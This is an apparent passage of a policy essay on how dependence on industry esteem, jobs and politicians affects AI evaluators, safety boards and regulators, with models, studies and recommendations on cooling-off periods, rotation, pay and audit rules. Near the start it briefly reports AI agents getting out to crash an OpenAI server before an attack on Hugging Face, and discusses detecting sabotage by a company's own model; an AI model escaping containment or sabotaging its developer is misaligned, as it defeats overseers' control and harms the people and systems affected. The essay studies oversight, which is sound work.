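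| Adopt a training method that makes models cheaper but harder to monitor | Partly | Two members can estimate what the company would lose, and all seven can decide whether to accept it |
| Decide whether the company could detect sabotage by its own model | Poorly | Only two members can follow the evidence, and experts disagree about the methods |
| Decide whether a pause would just help a less careful rival | Poorly | It depends on forecasts that technical knowledge doesn't make much easier |

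After agents crashed a server at OpenAI on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later, according to Not For Private Gain. The attack on Hugging Face followed. A board wouldn't have needed to understand how the agents had got out to ask why OpenAI was resuming the evaluations before the company had found out.

The board should commission an outside evaluation of the risk of sabotage and be prepared for an inconclusive result. It can still decide what the company may do in the meantime.

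### Will the outsiders defer to the experts?

One objection is that the five outsiders will do whatever the two technical members recommend. The two people closest to the industry would then make every important decision, and the other five would only make the board look independent.

Outsiders should defer on some things, so the judge shouldn't overrule the two experts if both think a test is sound. But expertise in AI gives nobody special authority to decide how much risk to accept, which is a separate question from how likely a disaster is. US nuclear regulators aim for less than a one in 10,000 chance per year of serious damage to a reactor's core. Christiano's 4% is 400 times that, though the comparison is rough because his figure is a personal estimate for AI as a whole. A retired nuclear regulator could accept his estimate completely and still conclude that the company should slow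 down.

The board can make this easier by having each expert write down a probability, and what would change it, before they confer. It can also agree in advance how to handle disagreements. Suppose, for illustration, that each expert would object to 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for pausing a release | Dangerous models paused | Safe models paused |
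|---|---|---|
| Both experts must object | 36% | 1% |
| One objection is enough | 84% | 19% |

If five in every 100 models are dangerous, the stricter rule stops two or three more of them but also pauses about 17 more safe ones. The outsiders don't need to understand the tests to decide whether the extra pauses are justified. They can also apply the rule without contradicting an expert, because one objection triggers a pause whether or not they agree with it.

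The rule doesn't help if the two experts always agree, because the board then pauses 60% of dangerous models whichever rule it uses. It also doesn't help if both have softened their estimates to avoid embarrassing friends. The board's staff should therefore be able to bring in a third expert whom neither expert recommended, and the outsiders should do this occasionally even when the two agree.

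## Staffing outside evaluators and AI regulators

A safety board can meet once a month, so a retired judge can serve on it. But the board relies on specialists who work full time reading logs, rerunning tests and writing reports. Evaluation organisations and regulators need those skills, so they can't fill most of their posts with people from outside the AI field, as a board can. They have to limit how much their staff's existing dependence on the AI industry's esteem affects their work.

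### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period weakens an evaluator's incentive to please a possible employer, but it does little about socialisation, since an evaluator who has to wait a year before joining a company keeps the same friends and beliefs.

Financial auditing has a cooling-off rule. After the Enron scandal, Congress barred US audit firms from auditing a company if its finance chief had worked on the company's audit for the same firm in the previous year. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. Charnock and colleagues mention cooling-off periods for embedded evaluators, but as a way to protect companies' trade secrets.

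The purpose affects which employers the rule covers. In the earlier example of an overseer with five possible employers, going easy on one company raised her chance of an offer there by 10 percentage points and lowered it by 1 point at each of the other four. Suppose a one-year wait makes a job worth half as much to her.

| Rule | What leniency gains her | What it loses her elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
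| No rule | 10 | 4 |
| One-year wait before joining the company she assessed | 5 | 4 |
| Longer wait for that company, which cuts the job's value to 30% | 3 | 4 |
| One-year wait before joining any AI company | 5 | 2 |
| One-year wait before joining a rival of the company she assessed | 10 | 2 |

Only the longer wait for the assessed company makes diligence the better choice. An industry-wide wait halves both the gain and the loss from leniency, so she still gains overall by being lenient, though the smaller gain might no longer outweigh her sense of duty. The last rule is worse than having none. A company that only wanted to protect its secrets might write that rule, because it has no reason to stop her from bringing them back.

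The best evidence on the drawbacks of restricting regulators' later jobs comes from the state commissions that regulate US utilities. Law and Long (2011), in *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners*, compared states that restrict commissioners' later jobs with states that don't. Commissioners in states with restrictions were less likely to move to the private sector afterwards, so the laws seem to work as intended. But those commissioners had less expertise and served shorter terms. The states may differ in other ways, but we would expect these results if the laws discouraged people with good prospects in the industry from becoming commissioners.

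Federal rules show how a badly chosen threshold can fail. Senior US officials may not lobby their old agency for a year after they leave, and for most of them seniority depends on salary. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao found that salaries cluster just below the threshold, which suggests that the officials most interested in industry jobs accept lower pay to escape the rule. An AI regulator could instead apply the waiting period to anyone who has decided a matter about a particular company. An official could avoid that rule only by staying out of decisions about the company she wants to join, which the public would want anyway.

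It is unclear whether cooling-off periods make overseers tougher, because the evidence from research on SEC lawyers is mixed. If the period covers only the companies an evaluator has assessed, she can still try to impress other companies that might hire her.

Paying evaluators during the waiting period before joining an AI company would make the rule easier to accept. If four of an organisation's 35 evaluators left for AI companies each year and each received a year's salary, the payroll would rise by about 11%. A well-funded nonprofit could afford that, but the payment would not make up for the lost income of someone whose new salary would have been several times the old one.

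A waiting period before joining an evaluator would also make a new hire's expertise less useful, because knowledge of AI systems goes out of date quickly. A former company engineer could start at once if she evaluated only companies other than her former employer for the first year or two.

### Rotation

Rotating overseers mainly limits socialisation, by moving them before they grow too attached to the people they check. US rules, for example, limit the lead partner on a public company's audit to five years in a row.

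Studies of rotating audit partners have had mixed results. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors in China required more corrections to companies' draft accounts in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. But Litt, Sharma and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*, found that US companies' financial reporting was worse in the first two years under a new partner than in the last two under the old one. A new partner may notice problems the old one missed but knows less about the company, and in AI oversight either effect could outweigh the other.

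By the last year, when the extra corrections appeared, the departing partner had already spent years with the client. The partner may have made them because a successor was about to read the files. If so, rotation also changes incentives by making silence easier to discover. In the earlier model of an overseer's decision, an overseer whose silence nobody could discover reported a defect only if the weight she put on the industry's esteem was below 0.23. That limit was 0.44 in the starting case, where outsiders might find out.

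How long each evaluator stays may matter less than the handover. In the earlier invented example of an embedded evaluator, the share of subtle defects that the public learned about rose from 38% in her first year to 53% in her third, then fell to 42% in her fifth. Replacing her every two years gives an average of about 45%, and replacing her every three, four or five years gives 47%, 48% and 47%.

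An evaluator's successor from the same small organisation may be a friend who doesn't want to embarrass her, so it would be better if the successor came from a different one. In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to embed several evaluation organisations and let them publish how their conclusions differ, which would make such handovers easier. But each company would have to vet more people and trust them with its secrets.

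Rotation also has a limit in AI evaluation that it doesn't have in auditing. An evaluator who spends three years each at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google will be less attached to any one of them, but she will have friends at all three.

### Pay and secure jobs

Paying evaluators and regulators more makes industry jobs less tempting to them, and it may also improve hiring by attracting people who would otherwise never apply. But it does not stop an evaluator from adopting a company's view of its own risks.

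Evidence from Argentina suggests that pay works best in combination with checks. In *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) compared the prices that public hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for basic supplies. Hospitals with better-paid purchasing officers paid less, but only in the later phase of the crackdown, when monitoring was moderate. In the first months, when monitoring was most intense, officers' pay made no detectable difference. The study is about corruption, so it is weak evidence about the effects of friendship between overseers and the industry. But an overseer who pleases a future employer, like an official who takes a bribe, may be weighing present pay against a possible gain.

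Most overseers can't realistically match AI companies' salaries. Job security is cheaper, and an evaluator with a five-year contract doesn't need to think about her next job while she is writing this year's report. There is some evidence for it in utility regulation, where longer terms for regulators went with lower household bills. METR could probably afford to offer it. The $71 million it raised in 2026 would cover its roughly 35 employees for about five years if each costs $400,000 a year in salary and overheads, which is a guess. METR also has to pay for computing and will want to grow.

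The US government's testing centre, CAISSI, is in a much weaker position. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to an Associated Press story carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In six months, METR raised about seven times CAISSI's annual budget. The centre has also lost staff, and in 2026 it went through two directors in a few months. It fired the first within days of hiring them, and the second resigned. Talented researchers deciding where to work might reasonably worry about this instability as well as the salary.

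Congress allows several financial regulators to pay above the normal federal scale, and it could let AI regulators do the same. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support. OpenAI's request doesn't make more funding a bad idea, but no company should have a say in how the centre spends the money.

### Who could be the second audience?

A second audience changes an overseer's incentives by giving her someone outside the AI industry to impress. If she also comes to see herself as a member of that audience, this may counteract some of her socialisation into the industry. The best evidence that this works comes from stock analysts.

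An analyst at a brokerage firm recommends shares to investors, while bankers at the same firm may want business from the companies she covers. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts between 1983 and 2000. Accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious firm, and among equally accurate analysts, so were the optimistic ones. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, for analysts covering companies whose shares their own firm had helped to sell.

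Large investors such as pension funds, by contrast, wanted sound recommendations because they lost money on bad ones. They also voted in annual rankings of analysts and chose which brokerages to trade through. In *Conflicts of Interest in Sell-Side Research and the Moderating Role of Institutional Investors* (2007), Ljungqvist, Marston and colleagues examined recommendations from 1994 to 2000. Analysts were more optimistic than their peers when their firm had a banking relationship with the company, but less so when institutional investors owned more of its shares. Where institutional ownership was higher, analysts also made more accurate forecasts and changed their ratings sooner after a sharp fall in price.

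Large investors may simply prefer companies that are easier to judge. They also paid commissions, so the study can't separate the effect of their respect from that of their money. The second audience didn't solve the problem, because analysts as a group were far too optimistic in the late 1990s. But the study suggests that an overseer can be less lenient without cutting her ties to an industry when someone competent checks her work and can reward her for getting it right.

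Insurers look like the closest match in AI, since an insurer that relies on a lenient evaluation may have to pay for the accident. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to require explicit cover from AI companies that sell to governments. Insurance is less useful for the worst risks, because an insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million loses the same amount in a $600 million accident as in a catastrophe.

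The insurers' experts may also come from the same community as the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues list their co-author Rajiv Dattani under the AI Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI. Bak-Coleman notes that Dattani is on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. An evaluator hoping to impress the insurance industry could therefore be judged by a former colleague, though these ties aren't a sign of misconduct.

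Courts are good at finding omissions. An evaluator who expects a hostile lawyer to ask what she left out has a reason to keep careful notes and explain her choices. But courts usually get involved only after something has gone wrong, and each side pays its own experts.

Legislatures can notice that an evaluator has stopped reporting before an accident happens. In August 2026 Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports, although nobody had been hurt. Evaluators also seem willing to be frank with legislators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assemblymember, told Johnson that some evaluators had admitted to her that they watch what they say so that companies will "let us back in." But few legislators can judge a technical finding, and many would rather hear one that suits their party.

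Academic fields outside AI may be the most practical place for evaluators to earn esteem. Computer security researchers already earn respect by exposing flaws in other people's systems, and statisticians by exposing bad inferences. An evaluator who held a joint post in a university statistics department would depend on statisticians for her next promotion, and they would have no reason to mind if her report embarrassed an AI company. Confidentiality is the main difficulty, because a department can't give her credit for work it isn't allowed to read. Companies could let two or three senior academics read the full reports under the same secrecy rules that apply to the evaluators.

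### Gaps in AEF-1 and the Illinois audit law

Evaluators have begun to write their own rules on independence. The AEF-1 standard of December 2025 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The organisations that wrote the standard are therefore among those it is meant to restrain. Many professions began by writing their own rules, but this conflict of interest is a reason to look carefully at what the standard leaves out.

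Bak-Coleman contrasts AEF-1's question about current employment with the policy of the scientific journal *PNAS*, which covers competing interests from the previous 48 months. A similar rule would have required the researcher who moved from OpenAI to METR to declare his old job in the checklist. Evaluators could easily adopt such a rule, because it requires disclosure without excluding anyone.

AEF-1 also bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar a rival from doing so. A rival's shareholding only has to be disclosed. Two American heart associations have stricter rules for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company whose product competes with one in the guideline can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

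That could work well for AI evaluators. A former employee could explain how a company's monitoring system works and what might be wrong with it, while someone with fewer ties decided how serious the problem was and how to word it. Those judgements are ambiguous, which is where dependence should matter most.

Evaluators who own shares in AI companies need a firmer rule. If an evaluator still has $5 million of stock from an old job at an AI company, a report that lowered the company's share price by 2% would cost her $100,000, and a report that hurt a rival might make her money. Brundage and colleagues are right that excluding everyone with such holdings could leave too few auditors. A reasonable compromise would require her to disclose the holding and bar her from leading any audit of that company or a competitor until she has sold the shares. In the meantime, she could advise on narrow technical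 questions about companies in which she has no stake.

Illinois has gone further than the evaluators by putting some rules into law. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to hire an outside auditor every year if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm DWT.

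Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must name everyone involved and disclose any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the findings. The developer has 30 days to publish the report. It may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but it can't redact something because it is embarrassing.

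The audit section has no cooling-off period, no requirement to rotate auditors and no restriction on hiring people who have just left the developer. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old rules. An auditor could work for the same developer for decades if the developer was satisfied.

The same two cases would turn out quite differently under different rules.

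| Rules | Evaluator is discussing a job with the company | Evaluator left the company six months ago |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Not caught by the employment question, though a general duty to disclose conflicts may apply | The same |
| Illinois law | She can continue, but the auditor must report any conflict | The same |
| US federal ethics rules | She must normally step aside | She must normally step aside from cases involving the company until a year has passed |

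The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has complied with the law and with its own published safety framework. Much of that is a matter of fact, which should limit the damage from dependence. An auditor who wants to please the developer can't easily report that it published a document when it didn't, though she has more freedom in assessing its internal controls. She also isn't asked whether the framework is any good, so a company with modest promises could easily pass.

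Other states could fill these gaps. Connecticut's pilot scheme can select up to five expert organisations to assess AI systems, and a bill in Ohio would offer a voluntary licence to organisations independent of the AI industry, according to Kalkar and colleagues. California's new law requires organisations that want its official designation to show that they are independent. The agency in charge could define independence to include a waiting period between jobs.

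### Staff and conflict rules in government

Governments recruit from the same community as evaluators do. Christiano, for example, works at CAISI, which was called the US AI Safety Institute when he joined. The UK's AI Security Institute hired its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI. Such hires gave both institutes technical credibility when they had little other leverage, since neither began with the legal power to demand access to a model.

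CAISSI's staff work under stricter conflict-of-interest rules than METR's. A US federal employee who is negotiating for a job with a company commits a crime if she takes a substantial part in a specific matter that affects the company's finances, unless she has a waiver. The METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic during its November assessment could not normally have kept working on the assessment at CAISSI. UK civil servants need permission for some jobs they take soon after leaving, and the government can make them wait before starting or bar them from lobbying.

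These rules are aimed at jobs and money. They would not stop a British official from going easy on a friend at her old company. The US negotiation rule doesn't apply until job talks begin, so the patent examiners who favoured likely future employers would mostly have complied with it.

The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose AI, can call on a scientific panel of outside experts. Under the AI Act, panel members must be independent of every AI provider and publish a declaration of interests. They can send the AI Office a formal alert if they think a model poses a serious risk across the EU. Many panellists could also depend on the esteem of colleagues elsewhere, because they can keep their other posts while they serve.

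The independence rule is strict about formal ties but vague about other ties, so an academic whose students all go to work for AI companies could plausibly satisfy it. The AI Office has also hired technical specialists on contracts instead of as permanent officials, which speeds up hiring but means they will need another job later. The office is still developing its position on outside evaluators. The EU's code of practice calls for "adequately qualified independent external evaluators," and the AI Office has held a workshop on what that should mean, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

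### Dependence on politicians

A regulator with few ties to the industry can still depend heavily on someone else. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, even though the centre is part of the Commerce Department. Its sources were two anonymous former officials.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, describes a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The move seems to have been under way for some time. The commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time it hired and fired its director. By August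 the centre had stopped publishing its reports.

The timing is consistent with political control, but it doesn't show that the White House stopped the reports or changed any finding. A tiny agency that keeps losing its leaders might stop publishing even without political pressure. Some people quoted by the Associated Press also thought the move could bring the centre more attention and money.

The earlier model can show what is at stake. Let *b* be the weight that an official puts on the approval of politicians who control her job, and *M* what she loses with them by reporting a defect. The remaining weight, 1 − *a* − *b*, goes to everyone else, so she reports if

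(1 − *a* − *b*) *p* (*G* + *S*) > *aL* + *bM*

In the starting case, *p*(*G* + *S*) is 7.8 and *L* is 10. An official who cares little about the industry, with *a* at 0.2, reports if *b* is zero, because 6.24 is well above 2. Now suppose *b* is 0.4 and the report would embarrass a government that has praised the company, so *M* is 10. Because 3.12 is less than 6, she keeps silent, as an official captured by the industry would, even though she cares little what it thinks.

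Politicians may also want a company to look bad. If *M* is −10, the right side becomes −2, and she reports the defect however weak the evidence is. Everyone, including the companies, would then have good reason to distrust her findings.

Political dependence can also restore industry influence. Critics told the Associated Press that CAISI's findings might be muted in deference to technology companies. An AI company might have friends among the people the centre's testers report to, even if it can't befriend the testers themselves.

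This also matters for outside evaluators, because two proposals in Congress would have the federal government license them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a discussion draft from June 2026 would give most of the licensing work to CAISSI, which appears in the draft under its earlier name. The other proposal would give the work to the Commerce Department. An evaluator who criticised a company the White House favoured could then worry about her organisation's licence as well as its access.

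### Advice for evaluators

In order of how good the evidence is, evaluation organisations and the people who fund them should do the following:

1. **Let someone else choose and pay the evaluator, and recheck part of the work.** The Gujarat experiment is the only randomised test of a whole package of remedies, and its effect was large. It measured pollution, so the place to start is with AI tests that a second team can rerun.
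2. **Keep people with close personal ties to a company out of lead roles there.** Spain's lottery for promotion committees gives good evidence that advisers and co-authors favour their own. Someone outside the organisation should decide who steps aside, since hardly any Spanish professors did so voluntarily. Spouses, close friends and recent collaborators should count, while people who have only met at conferences should not.
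3. **Require a paid wait before an evaluator joins a company whose assessment she led.** She should also step aside as soon as job talks begin. Patent examiners and rating analysts show that the problem is real, but there is much less evidence that waiting solves it. The rule should cover the assessed company first, and never only its rivals.
4. **Create joint posts with university departments outside AI.** The evidence from stock analysts is encouraging but comes from an audience with a great deal of money to spend.
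5. **Hand over the lead role after about four years, to someone from another organisation.** The studies of audit partners disagree, so this is a sensible precaution more than a proven remedy. The two evaluators should overlap for a couple of months to limit the loss of knowledge.

An organisation too small to do all of this should at least publish its staff's jobs, consulting work and job offers from the past four years. That would let readers judge for themselves, though it wouldn't make any evaluator less dependent.

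### Advice for regulators

Regulators already have public salaries and, in some cases, legal powers, so their priorities are different:

1. **Keep officials from deciding matters about a company they may soon want to join.** The patent study is strong evidence for this, and it suggests that waiting until job talks begin is too late. Anyone who decides a matter about a company should have to wait a year before working there.
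2. **Keep hiring from industry.** Several studies of financial regulators found that people who move between government and industry are no softer overall, and the utility commissions suggest that broad restrictions cost expertise. New recruits should stay away from their former employer for at least a year.
3. **Give senior officials long fixed terms and a budget that neither companies nor ministers can cut at will.** The evidence from utility regulation is only a correlation, but it points the right way and the cost is low.
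4. **Pay technical staff more, and check their work.** Higher pay on its own has little evidence behind it.
5. **Make publication a legal duty.** An agency should publish its test results by a set date unless a named official signs a public explanation for the delay. No study tests this for AI, but when CAISSI's reports stopped appearing, Congress had to ask why.
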